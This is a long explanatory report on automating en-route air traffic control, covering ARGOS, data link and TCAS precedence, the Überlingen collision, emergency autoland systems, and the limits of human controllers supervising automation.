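There is a strong case for starting with narrow limits. Engineers can test a system much more thoroughly if it handles only level flights in light traffic, and a fault can then affect only a few aircraft. Controllers keep working on the other flights, so they don't become full-time monitors. Path B follows this reasoning and lets Maastricht widen the limits step by step as evidence accumulates.

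The objection to narrow limits is that the system would do the easy work and return it to controllers when it becomes hard. Storms, equipment faults and emergencies make many flights complex at the same time, so the system would tend to hand work back just when controllers are busiest. Hendrickx presents the benefit of ARGOS partly as "less stress but more traffic", and the extra traffic is dangerous because controllers would have more flights to take over.

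In the earlier workload model, a controller who was busy 70% of the time could take 63 aircraft an hour at 40 seconds each. Suppose half the flights are easy and need 25 seconds each, and the other half need 55. If the machine takes all the easy ones, the controller can handle about 45 hard ones an hour, and the sector's total can rise to 90. This is less than double because the machine has removed half of the flights but only 31% of the work. The controller also no longer has easy flights between the hard ones.

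Now a storm makes every flight take 50% more of the controller's time. The 45 hard flights alone need 62 minutes of work in each hour. If the machine also hands back 20 of its own flights because they are no longer basic, the controller needs 74 minutes. Without the machine, the sector would have started with 63 flights and needed 63 minutes, which is also too much, but traffic managers would have had a much smaller excess to remove.

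Widening the machine's limits so that it can keep its flights in a storm would help, but the controller in this example is overloaded even if the machine hands nothing back. De Rooij suggests keeping a minimum number of flights under manual control and capping the total, so that the controller doesn't have to deal with too many unusual events at once. A safe cap would depend on how many flights people could handle after the machine withdraws. If the machine may withdraw suddenly, the cap is close to today's capacity, and automation reduces controllers' workload but allows hardly any extra traffic. If the machine gives 20 minutes' warning and keeps its current flights until someone accepts them, traffic managers have time to reduce the flow, and the cap can be higher.

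The centre therefore has to set limits on the system's authority and on traffic together. Narrow authority is reasonable at 2 a.m. with eight aircraft in the sector, because one controller can take back control of them all. The same authority would be reckless at noon if the centre had already relied on the system's help to justify accepting 90 aircraft an hour.

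## How would it communicate with controllers and pilots, and whose instruction prevails?

An autonomous system with the authority to turn an aircraft still depends on the crew to receive its instruction, accept it and fly it. Meanwhile, a controller or the aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment may give the crew a different instruction. Designers therefore have to decide how the system's clearances reach the cockpit and which instruction the crew should follow when two conflict.

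### From a decision to a turning aircraft

To issue the 15-degree right turn described earlier, the system first has to phrase it as a standard clearance, such as "turn right 15 degrees", because crews train on a fixed vocabulary and unfamiliar wording tends to prompt questions. It then sends the clearance by data link or voice.

With data link, the clearance appears as text on a cockpit screen, and the pilots press a key to accept it, refuse it or ask for time. If they accept, they set a new heading on the autopilot or enter a new route in the flight management computer, which holds the planned path. On some aircraft they can load the route straight from the message, which avoids typing errors. The ground system then checks radar for the turn. At 480 knots and a gentle bank, the aircraft will be a mile off its old track about 40 seconds after the turn begins, so the system can soon detect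 whether a crew that accepted the clearance is following it.

For voice communication, the system would read out the clearance in synthetic speech, the pilot would repeat it, and speech-recognition software would compare the two. If the software wrongly rejects a correct reply, the system can repeat the clearance, but if it accepts an incorrect one, the aircraft may climb to the wrong level. Designers should therefore make the system ask again whenever the software is unsure.

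Radio exchanges also inform other controllers listening to the frequency and help the speaking controller keep track of the traffic, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a Project Bluebird case study of an imagined trial. A data-link message leaves the frequency free, but only the crew that receives it knows about it.

Data link is also slower than voice. Maastricht launched the first operational service in the early 2000s, and an average exchange took 47 seconds, according to Flight International. The centre began with messages not critical to safety, such as transponder codes and direct routes. Networks may have become faster since, but a crew still has to notice the message, read it and answer. Before the Überlingen collision, the controller took just under 8 seconds to tell one crew by voice to descend, and the pilots, who were already watching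 the other aircraft, began to descend before the transmission ended.

In the earlier example, the conflict is eight minutes away, and a gentle turn could still resolve it with five minutes left. That gives the system three minutes, enough for three 47-second exchanges, so if the crew refuses the first turn because of a storm, the system can offer another.

If the system sends its first message two minutes before separation would be lost, an average exchange leaves 73 seconds. In Erzberger and Heere's worked case, a gentle turn still kept the aircraft 5 miles apart at that point, but a minute later no turn could. One refusal or slow reply would use up most of the remaining time. Data link therefore suits conflicts several minutes away, while instructions the crew must act on within about two minutes should go by voice.

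### What a downlinked flight plan adds

Radar shows where an aircraft is, but not where its flight management computer will take it next. In June 2022 Maastricht began collecting this information through automatic dependent surveillance–contract (ADS-C) (CANSO, *EUROCONTROL MUAC and Indra launch the world's most advanced controller-pilot communication system*, 2022). The ground system sets up an electronic "contract" with an aircraft that specifies which data to send and how often. The aircraft then transmits its planned route and levels without the crew or controller having to do anything.

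The ground system can use these data to catch a mistake before the aircraft flies it. For example, a crew might select the wrong one of two waypoints with the same code, the ambiguity that stopped NERL's software in 2023. Comparing the downlinked route with the clearance can reveal the error at the next report, perhaps many minutes before the aircraft turns the wrong way and the error becomes visible on radar.

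ATC Network's *MUAC starts operational use of ATN Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Contract (ADS-C)* also lists early detection of large turns as a benefit. Aircraft start to turn before they reach a waypoint to join the next leg smoothly. At 480 knots and a 15-degree bank, a 90-degree turn must begin 12.5 miles before the waypoint, and the aircraft cuts the corner by about 5 miles. A predictor that assumed a sharp corner could therefore misplace the aircraft by a whole separation minimum. The downlinked plan also shows where the aircraft is planned to finish its climb and begin its descent, points that are hard to predict from the ground.

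The plan is reliable only while the flight management computer is steering. If the pilots set a heading by hand, the aircraft will leave the planned path even though the plan in the computer looks correct.

By de Rooij's figures, only about 2% of Maastricht's daily flights could send these data in 2024, with 15% expected in 2026. If the equipped aircraft were spread randomly through the traffic, 5% of conflicting pairs would include at least one of them in 2024 and 27% in 2026. Since moving one aircraft is usually enough to resolve a conflict, a system that instructed only equipped aircraft could resolve at most about a quarter of the conflicts.

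### Collision avoidance as a precedent

TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, is already allowed to contradict a controller's instructions. ICAO's general name for such equipment is airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers the two types that European rules accept, TCAS II version 7.1 and the newer ACAS Xa. A European Union regulation (2025) exempts unmanned aircraft from the requirement to carry one of them.

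The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) explained how TCAS works in its report on Überlingen, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Every second, the equipment recalculates the time left until the closest approach to each nearby aircraft. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to the other aircraft, when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory if the predicted vertical gap is too small. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a radio link and choose opposite directions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

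A rough calculation shows why both crews should follow their advisories. Suppose two aircraft start at the same level. Each crew reacts in 5 seconds, as ICAO's training guidance expects, and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. By the closest approach, each aircraft has moved about 700 feet, so they pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, the gap is about 700 feet. If one crew manoeuvres against its advisory at the same rate, both aircraft move in the same direction and the gap is zero. Manoeuvring the wrong way can therefore be worse than having no TCAS, because it removes the separation the other crew's manoeuvre would have created.

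The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* currently requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory, and they must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller is also not responsible for separating the aircraft from others that its manoeuvre directly affects until the crew reports resuming its clearance and the controller acknowledges.

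Under ICAO procedures, stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS. Pilots may not depart from their clearance on the basis of a traffic advisory alone. Stanislaw Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL reported several cases in which pilots ignored a controller's instruction after only a traffic advisory or a glance at the traffic display.

TCAS has delegated authority with narrow, clear limits. It may order only vertical manoeuvres, only shortly before a predicted close approach, and only until the conflict is over. Pilots and controllers know in advance that its orders take precedence over a controller's clearance.

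### The Überlingen collision

In 2002 the order of priority was much less clear. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, with a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people on board died. The Zurich centre was controlling both aircraft, which had been flying level at 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at right angles.

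One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic because the second had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the sector layout and had put the radar display into a fallback mode, which raised the horizontal separation minimum from 5 to 7 miles and disabled the visual conflict alert. The controller did not know the alert was off, and nothing on the display showed it.

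The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines, and the backup telephone system had a fault. A delayed Airbus was approaching nearby Friedrichshafen on a different frequency, so the controller had to move between two workstations and repeatedly tried to telephone the airport.

| Seconds before collision | On the ground | In the cockpits |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert sounds at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre, whose staff then try 11 times to telephone Zurich | The Tupolev crew is discussing an aircraft on its traffic display |
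| 103 | Last moment at which a normal descent would preserve the minimum | |
| 50 | | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend | The Tupolev crew begins to descend within seconds |
| 36 | | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev | Both aircraft are descending or about to |
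| 22 | | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The controller does not hear the Boeing's report | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS order to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions. The pilots had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, because the available simulators did not have it.

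The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the advisory came, because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. The captain followed the advisory, but the crew did not report it until 23 seconds later, after the copilot had returned and the frequency was free. A call from the Airbus on the other frequency partly drowned out the report.

The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It believed the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. It also blamed the staffing at Zurich and the contradictory rules on TCAS.

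The report's appendices, which open with the BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include objections from three countries. Bahrain, where the Boeing was based, wanted more emphasis on management failures. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the instructions to the Tupolev and could have avoided the collision. That seems harsh, because a lone pilot would have had to work out within seconds which aircraft the controller meant, and then disobey TCAS. Switzerland noted that the Tupolev had descended through its assigned level of 35,000 feet. If it had levelled off exactly there, the two aircraft might, by luck alone, have missed each other by about 100 feet.

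### A rule that everyone knows

In guidance sent to governments in 1997, ICAO had already advised pilots to follow the resolution advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction (quoted in ICAO, 2002). But this guidance was in an attachment about training, while ICAO's main operating procedures described the advisories as assistance and left pilots to use their "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control.

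The contradiction had already nearly caused a collision between two large airliners over Japan in January 2001. A controller's instruction conflicted with a resolution advisory, and a crew manoeuvred against its advisory, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). Passengers and crew were injured. In August 2002 ICAO asked governments to take urgent action, and in November 2003 it amended its procedures to require immediate compliance with resolution advisories, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004).

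A later incident, described by EUROCONTROL (2007), went much better. A Boeing 737 and an Airbus A320 received resolution advisories that conflicted with the controller's instructions. Both crews followed the advisories and told the controller, who gave no further instructions. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 miles apart horizontally.

Crews still do not always follow resolution advisories. In 2015 EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 en-route breaches of separation, seven of them in the most severe class. In two of those seven, a crew had failed to follow an advisory, and only luck prevented a collision. Training and monitoring are evidently needed as well as a clear rule.

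The BFU also recommended transmitting resolution advisories to controllers automatically. This would reduce the number of contradictory instructions, but it might not have saved the two aircraft at Überlingen. Zurich's radar display refreshed every 12 seconds, so an advisory sent through the radar could have appeared between 36 and 24 seconds before the collision. The controller repeated the instruction to descend 29 seconds before the collision, when the advisory might not yet have appeared. The priority rule therefore has to work even when one party does not yet know what the others have been told.

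### Adding a ground system

If an automated ground system helped keep aircraft separated, a crew could receive instructions from that system, a controller and its own TCAS. Existing rules determine which instruction prevails in most cases where they differ.

| Disagreement | Crew follows | What the ground does |
|---|---|---|
| The controller and the ground system give different clearances | The controller's | The system cancels its unsent messages and makes a new plan |
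| A clearance conflicts with a traffic advisory | The clearance | Controller and system continue as normal |
| A clearance conflicts with a resolution advisory | The resolution advisory | Controller and system leave the aircraft's path alone until the crew reports "clear of conflict" |
| A resolution advisory conflicts with a stall, windshear or ground-proximity warning | The warning | Controller and system continue to leave the path alone |

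Autonomy introduces a new case, in which the controller and the ground system disagree. It would be best to resolve the disagreement before any message reaches the cockpit, because pilots have no time to work out who or what sent each one. One way is to give either the controller or the system sole authority over each aircraft, as in ARGOS's shared mode.

Pilots who read a data-link message late could mistake it for a new instruction. For example, the system might send "climb to 33,000 feet" 20 seconds before the controller tells the crew by voice to stay at 31,000, and the pilots might notice the text only after obeying the controller. The system should therefore withdraw its message as soon as the controller takes over the aircraft, and the controller should tell the crew to disregard it. To do this, the system needs a record of every voice instruction, entered by the controller or by speech-recognition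 software.

Timing makes it especially important to keep the ground system and TCAS from contradicting each other. TSAFE, NASA's program for short-range conflicts, would act alone one minute before separation is lost. At the Überlingen closing speed of about 710 knots, the aircraft would lose 5-mile separation 25 seconds before colliding, so TSAFE would send its instruction 85 seconds before impact. If the exchange took 47 seconds, the crew would answer 38 seconds before impact, just before TCAS issued its advisory.

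TSAFE orders only turns, which do not directly oppose a climb or descent. An order to change level could reproduce the contradiction at Überlingen. This risk is a serious drawback of the emergency level change suggested earlier for a misaligned antenna. A 1,000-foot change sent by voice in 8 seconds and flown at 1,500 feet per minute would finish about 37 seconds before impact, with almost no time to spare. An order sent by data link would probably come too late. The ground system should therefore stop ordering level changes well before TCAS is likely to act, and stop instructing both aircraft if it learns that either has received an advisory.

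The controllers' guidance *ACAS* explains that crews fly a collision-avoidance manoeuvre before they report it. The first sign on the ground may therefore be an unexplained climb or descent. If the system treated this as disobedience and repeated its clearance, it would be making the Zurich controller's mistake.

### What the controller needs to be told

A controller supervising a ground system needs to know what the system has detected, how certain the detection is, what the system proposes or has done, how much time remains to intervene, and what authority the system is using. The display might show the following for two of the earlier examples.

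| Information | Converging aircraft | Misaligned radar antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The aircraft will pass 3 miles apart in 8 minutes | One radar disagrees with a second radar and with ADS-B |
| Certainty | 9 chances in 10 of a breach | Very likely the antenna, but a clock fault is possible |
| Action | Turn the second aircraft 15 degrees right | Switch the display to the second radar |
| Time to intervene | Sends in 2 minutes 40 seconds | Switches in 30 seconds |
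| Authority | Acts unless the controller cancels | Acts unless the controller or a technician cancels |

The display must show whether the system is proposing an action or has already taken it, because "Turn right 15 degrees" could mean either. The display should also show whether the crew has accepted a clearance, because an unanswered one provides no protection yet.

Certainty is harder to present. The Project Bluebird case study suggests using the reinforcement-learning agent's prediction of its future score as a warning signal, since a sudden fall may mean the situation is getting worse. But the score combines safety with other goals, so a low prediction need not mean danger. Researchers would have to compare the predictions with what happened in many real situations before a controller could rely on them. The chance of a breach is easier to understand and check, because about nine in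 ten of the conflicts that the system rates at 90% should end in a breach if nobody acts.

Controllers may also want a reason. The case study recommends contrastive explanations, which describe what would have led to a different decision. In the earlier crossing example, the display might read, "The second aircraft will pass 2.8 miles away. If it were 6 miles farther back, no action would be needed." A controller can quickly check this against the radar picture. Developers and regulators need different explanations, such as how the agent's training score weighted safety against efficiency.

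Even a good explanation takes time to read. In the earlier workload model, five seconds of reading per aircraft would cut the sector's capacity from 63 aircraft an hour to 56, and twenty seconds would cut it to 42, the same loss as in the thunderstorm example. A short reason with more detail on request therefore seems better than a full account of every decision. A fluent explanation could also encourage too much trust, and it does not replace checking that the decision was safe.

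On the night of the collision, the equipment at Zurich detected the danger, but the warning still failed. The BFU recommended that workstations show when the conflict alert is unavailable, that nobody be able to turn its volume down too far, and that it keep sounding until a controller acknowledges it. These rules are sensible for a rare, urgent warning, but applying them to every message from an automated system would make the control room unbearable, particularly if most alarms were false. The system could just list routine actions, play a sound when it needs a decision, and use a continuous alarm only when someone must act within a minute or two.

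### When communication fails

When the system sends a clearance and gets no reply, the crew may not have received it, may be flying it without having answered, or may be about to refuse it. More acknowledgements cannot remove all doubt, because the last one could always be lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem.

The system can monitor whether the aircraft makes the instructed turn. Until that is clear, its plan should keep the aircraft separated whether or not the crew turns. The system should not send a different clearance by data link in the meantime, because the crew might receive both. If the matter becomes urgent, the controller or the system should call by voice and explicitly cancel the earlier text message.

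The right response depends on which link has failed.

- *One aircraft's radio.* The crew sets a special transponder code and follows a published procedure, so the ground can predict roughly where the aircraft will go. The system should try data link, and keep other traffic out of the way.
- *A blocked frequency.* A transmit switch stuck in one cockpit can stop everyone else from talking. Maastricht's first data-link messages included one asking crews to check for this.
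- *All of a facility's radios.* Philadelphia's controllers have faced this several times. Data link helps only if it uses different lines and power supplies. Otherwise, neighbouring centres have to contact the aircraft.
- *The link between the system and the controller.* If the system can still reach aircraft but the controller cannot see what it is doing, it should start nothing new, as when traffic exceeds its limits, and alert someone by another route.

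In all four cases, ensured separation gives people time to respond, but it cannot help if an aircraft leaves its clearance.

### Aircraft that change course by themselves

Some aircraft now have systems that take over when the pilots are unconscious or fail to react. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper by the international federation of controllers' associations, describes several of them.

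| System | What activates it | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Dassault Automatic Descent Mode | Loss of cabin pressure above 30,000 feet with the autopilot on | Turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet |
| Airbus automatic emergency descent, on the A350 | Loss of cabin pressure and no crew reaction for 15 seconds | Holds its heading or moves about 3 miles right of its route, then descends to about 10,000 feet, or higher over mountains |
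| Garmin Autoland, on some light aircraft and small jets | A passenger, or automatic detection of an inactive pilot | Usually flies straight and level for 25 seconds, then turns towards an airport within 200 miles and lands |

The Airbus and Garmin systems set the general emergency transponder code, 7700, and Autoland also broadcasts its planned actions by radio. But controllers can't tell from the code which system is flying or what it will do next. At 480 knots and a 15-degree bank, a 90-degree turn would carry an aircraft 12.5 miles to one side, far more than the Airbus offset. European procedures call for pilots to turn off their route before an emergency descent, but an A350 holding its heading would continue straight ahead.

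Autoland systems can also activate falsely. In September 2024, an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet approaching Austin, Texas, and its autoland system activated twice, for 10 seconds each time. The pilot landed safely.

IFATCA supports these systems because they save lives, but it wants ICAO to standardise their behaviour and controllers to receive training on them. A policy drafted for its April 2026 conference would require the systems to follow the same ICAO procedures as piloted aircraft. The paper also argues that controllers should not be accountable for a loss of separation that an unstandardised system causes. It says the aircraft has taken over decisions about its own path, so controllers should clear other traffic out of its way and not expect it to obey instructions.

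This division of work seems right, but the TCAS rule can't simply be extended to cover it. A resolution advisory usually lasts less than a minute, so suspending the controller's responsibility for separation is tolerable. A 200-mile flight to an airport at 250 knots would take 48 minutes. Other aircraft must stay clear throughout, and only the ground can ensure that. Autoland can follow a TCAS resolution advisory, but this protects the aircraft only in the last seconds before a possible collision. An automated separator should treat the aircraft as one it can't instruct, and plan around every path the aircraft might plausibly take.

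Two European research projects, SOLO and RESPONSE, are studying the problem. In SOLO's tests, an aircraft whose crew was incapacitated en route kept to a path known on the ground for seven minutes before heading for an airport. This gives controllers much more warning than Autoland's 25 seconds. Another option considered in the tests was to stop other landings once the aircraft was 25 or 50 miles from the runway. At an average of 180 knots, that would close the runway for about 8 or 17 minutes, and an airport that handles 40 landings an hour would lose roughly 6 or 11 of them.

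SOLO's advisers had not settled who is responsible for separation during an automatic landing. Its designers planned to broadcast each radio message several times but had not included a way for the aircraft to repeat one on request. In December 2025, participants suggested a dedicated transponder code for incapacitated crews. A ground system could detect such a code at the next radar update, without having to interpret a synthetic voice on a busy frequency.

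## Can a controller supervise the system and take over from it?

Most plans for automation on the ground assume that a controller will take over when the machine can't act, whereas an automatic landing system takes over when the pilots can't. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (2004), from Eurocontrol's air traffic management programme (EATM), gives the usual reason for relying on controllers, which is that neither hardware nor software is totally reliable, so ATM will always need people, even though they are fallible too.

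The argument for human supervision has four premises. When the machine fails, the controller:

1. notices the failure;
2. understands the traffic well enough to choose a response;
3. has time to carry it out;
4. has kept the skill to do so.

The controller can rescue the situation only if all four conditions hold at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the controller would succeed about 66% of the time.

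The first premise is easier to meet in some failures than in others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, in which a person takes over when a system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, in which a person has to spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. A machine can raise an alarm when it reaches its limits, but if it misses a conflict, the controller sees a normal screen.

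### Noticing the failure

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a concept in which pilots share responsibility for separation. A decision aid pointed out conflicts between aircraft. When it was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

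Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, also found that controllers did significantly worse with an imperfect aid. They tended to do worse when the aid missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, though this difference was only marginally significant. This is plausible because a false alarm directs the controller to a pair of aircraft to check, while a miss gives no cue.

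Psychologists call insufficient checking of a machine "complacency". According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with monitoring for their attention. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs, and a controller who spent two seconds on each pair would need more than six minutes to check them all.

Even an aid that works properly can draw attention away from other traffic. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) studied losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that happened even though the conflict detection tool worked as designed. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that controllers who spend time examining the tool's warnings have less time to look for conflicts themselves. They did not measure this effect, but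 it fits the laboratory results.

Too little work can reduce vigilance, the ability to keep detecting rare events during long periods of monitoring. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and concluded that controllers with too little to do disengage, and that overloaded controllers also perform worse. It lists passivity caused by automation among the main influences on vigilance, along with workload, time of day and time spent at the workstation. Logs don't record lapses of attention, so investigators can't easily tell how often they contribute to incidents.

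Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined 12 studies for the FAA and estimated that an aid needs to be right only about 65% of the time to improve the joint performance of person and machine. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Whether the FAA's conflict probe, which predicts conflicts from flight plans, met the threshold depended on how its accuracy was scored. It passed easily if it got credit for every harmless pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, but failed if it got credit for none.

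An aid can therefore make the sector safer while making the controller a worse backup. Suppose a controller working alone misses 5% of conflicts and a machine misses 1%. If the controller still caught 95% of the conflicts that the machine missed, together they would miss 1 in 2,000. If supervising the machine made the controller less alert and cut that catch rate to 50%, they would miss 1 in 200, which is still a tenth of what the controller would miss alone. But a safety calculation that used the 95% rate would underestimate the missed conflicts by a factor of ten.

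### Understanding the traffic

A controller who notices a failure still has to work out what the aircraft are doing. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured how much the type of automation affects this. They split 204 university students into two equal groups, and each student handled simulated traffic in three half-hour sessions. For one group, the automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same level, and the student decided whether they were in conflict and intervened if so. For the other group, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. For both groups, the automation handled 24 conflicts correctly and failed on the same six.

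Students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones it missed than students with less automation. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would close by 3.2 nautical miles in that time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The students with more automation reported only slightly less workload, and that difference could have been due to chance.

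They did trust their automation considerably more, although it was no more reliable, which is a good example of overtrust. But when students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were more likely to resolve the conflicts it missed, whereas in the team's previous experiment, rising trust had made students slower. Trust probably does harm only when it is higher than the automation's reliability justifies, and a trust rating alone isn't enough to tell whether it is.

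Students did worse when they were tired or busy. For each point a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. This is a concern for handovers in storms, when controllers already have more to do.

Professional controllers would probably understand the traffic faster than students. But the students' automation failed every 15 minutes on average, so they had good reason to watch it. A system fit for real traffic would fail far less often, so its supervisors would be less prepared when it did.

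### A time budget

Whether the third premise holds depends mostly on how early someone learns of the conflict. Suppose the machine reports that it can't resolve a conflict, either eight or two minutes before separation would be lost. The table allows 8 seconds for a voice instruction, as at Überlingen, and 20 seconds for the crew to start the turn, as in the earlier example. The other times are assumptions.

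| Step | Time taken | Time left if found 8 minutes ahead | Time left if found 2 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 15 seconds | 7 min 45 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Understand the traffic | 45 seconds | 7 min 0 s | 1 min 0 s |
| Decide what to do | 15 seconds | 6 min 45 s | 45 s |
| Transmit by voice | 8 seconds | 6 min 37 s | 37 s |
| Crew starts the turn | 20 seconds | 6 min 17 s | 17 s |

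In Erzberger and Heere's worked case, a gentle turn could still prevent the loss of separation 73 seconds beforehand, but no turn could do so 13 seconds beforehand. With eight minutes' notice, the controller therefore has about five minutes to spare, which is enough to offer another turn if the crew refuses the first, or to deal with four other conflicts beforehand at 68 seconds each.

With two minutes' notice, the crew starts turning 4 seconds before the point at which no turn worked. If the controller took the extra 12 seconds that Griffiths and colleagues measured, the turn would start too late.

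A controller gets eight minutes only if something detects the problem that early. Rein and colleagues describe two warning tools at the FAA's en route centres. The conflict probe can predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, but it relies on flight plans and recorded clearances. The simpler conflict alert uses only current speed and heading, and predicts conflicts two to three minutes ahead. If an automated separator missed a conflict because a recorded clearance was wrong, the probe might miss it for the same reason. The controller's first warning could then come from the conflict alert, no more than three minutes before the conflict.

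### More traffic than one person can handle

The budget also assumes that the controller has only a few conflicts to resolve. In the earlier workload model, one controller could handle 63 aircraft an hour at 40 seconds each. Suppose automation lets the sector accept 120 an hour, then stops without warning. About 20 aircraft are in the sector. If traffic managers need ten minutes to stop the flow, the controller has more than 13 minutes of work to do in that time. At 63 aircraft an hour, the controller would have only 7 minutes of work in the same period.

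This estimate leaves out the time to learn what the machine was doing with each flight. At five seconds per aircraft, that adds a minute and a half. A second controller could help, but only if one is nearby and ready to take part of the sector. De Rooij and colleagues report that, by reducing workload, automation at Maastricht might let the same staff run larger or busier sectors, and might eventually let one controller work alone where two do now. Both changes would use up the spare human capacity that a takeover requires.

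If the centre named the controller as the fallback without capping traffic as described earlier, the controller could not do the job. Gaube and colleagues call such arrangements an illusion of human control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially if others still hold them responsible for the outcome. It says that automating a task whenever feasible is a poor rule that may reduce people's capacity to respond.

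### Keeping the skill

If a controller resolves 20 conflicts in a shift and a machine takes over 95% of them, the controller is left with one. It will often be difficult, since the machine handles the easy ones first. Controllers trained before automation would gradually lose practice, and new recruits might never get enough.

The evidence for skill loss is weaker than the evidence on noticing failures. According to de Rooij and colleagues, controllers reported that their skills had eroded when traffic collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic, but these were the controllers' own impressions. Laboratory studies are usually too short to measure the effect. The simulation in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* goes from high automation to present-day tools and then to malfunctioning automation in 24 minutes. This is a reasonable way to study sudden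 changes in workload, but it can't show how a year of monitoring affects a controller's skills.

### Giving each side whole flights

ARGOS's shared mode would keep controllers in practice by leaving some flights entirely to them. In the first Delft trial of this idea, de Rooij and colleagues found that the six controllers always left at least half of the flights in the sector to the program, and sometimes all of them. On average, flights were under manual control for only 23% of their time in the sector.

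The controllers rated their workload every three minutes, and the ratings did not fall as the program's share rose. One reason is that the controllers still issued 51% of the clearances, often during brief takeovers, even though the program handled most of the flying time. Of the flights that passed between the program and the controller, the controller handled 43% for less than a minute.

The program's limits explain much of this. It separated its own flights only by changing their levels, and the controller had to resolve every conflict between those flights and the controller's own. It also didn't show where it would start a climb or descent, so several controllers took flights back beforehand to avoid surprises. In his thesis, de Rooij concluded that the automation should be able to give the same instructions as a controller.

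The controllers in the trial also had little workload for automation to remove. The sector held 21 aircraft on average, about as many as Maastricht's controllers handle now, and nobody had to use the radio. One controller, who had delegated nearly everything, began redirecting flights by hand after an hour as a "test of the automation". The researchers thought this might have been a sign of boredom.

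Dividing the flights between the controller and the program did not solve the supervision problem either. All six controllers said they paid less attention to the program's flights, which appeared in blue, although they knew they were still responsible for them. In the one short-term conflict between a manual and an automated flight, the alert surprised the controller, who had not noticed the other aircraft in "a sea of blue aircraft".

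With six controllers and one run each, these results can only suggest what to test next. Handling some flights manually may keep a controller in practice without making that person a good monitor of the other flights. For the division to work as intended, the machine would then have to keep its own flights clear of all others without relying on the controller to check.

### Advice that controllers will accept

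Supervision can also fail because a controller rejects a good decision. Hilburn, Westin and Borst recorded how controllers resolved simulated conflicts and later showed them the same solutions as if a machine had produced them. The controllers rejected some of their own solutions.

The controllers may have held the advice to a higher standard because they thought it came from a machine, or their preferences may have changed, since most conflicts have several good solutions. In either case, a rejection is weak evidence that the advice was bad, and even a machine that copied a controller perfectly would sometimes have its advice rejected. Acceptance is just as hard to interpret, as with the SMART reroutes that managers approve.

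Matching advice to a controller's style seems to help. De Rooij and colleagues report that Westin and colleagues found it affected acceptance more than making the machine's reasoning visible did. Wickens argued in a NASA talk that such transparency could improve people's response to failures without losing the benefits of automation. The two positions are compatible because accepting advice and detecting a failure are different tasks. Controllers may approve a familiar-looking solution more readily even when it is wrong.

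Another drawback of matching the machine to each controller is that its behaviour may change whenever a new controller takes over the sector. A single style that most controllers at a centre recognise would avoid this, and seems a better first aim.

### Rotation, rehearsal and slower handover

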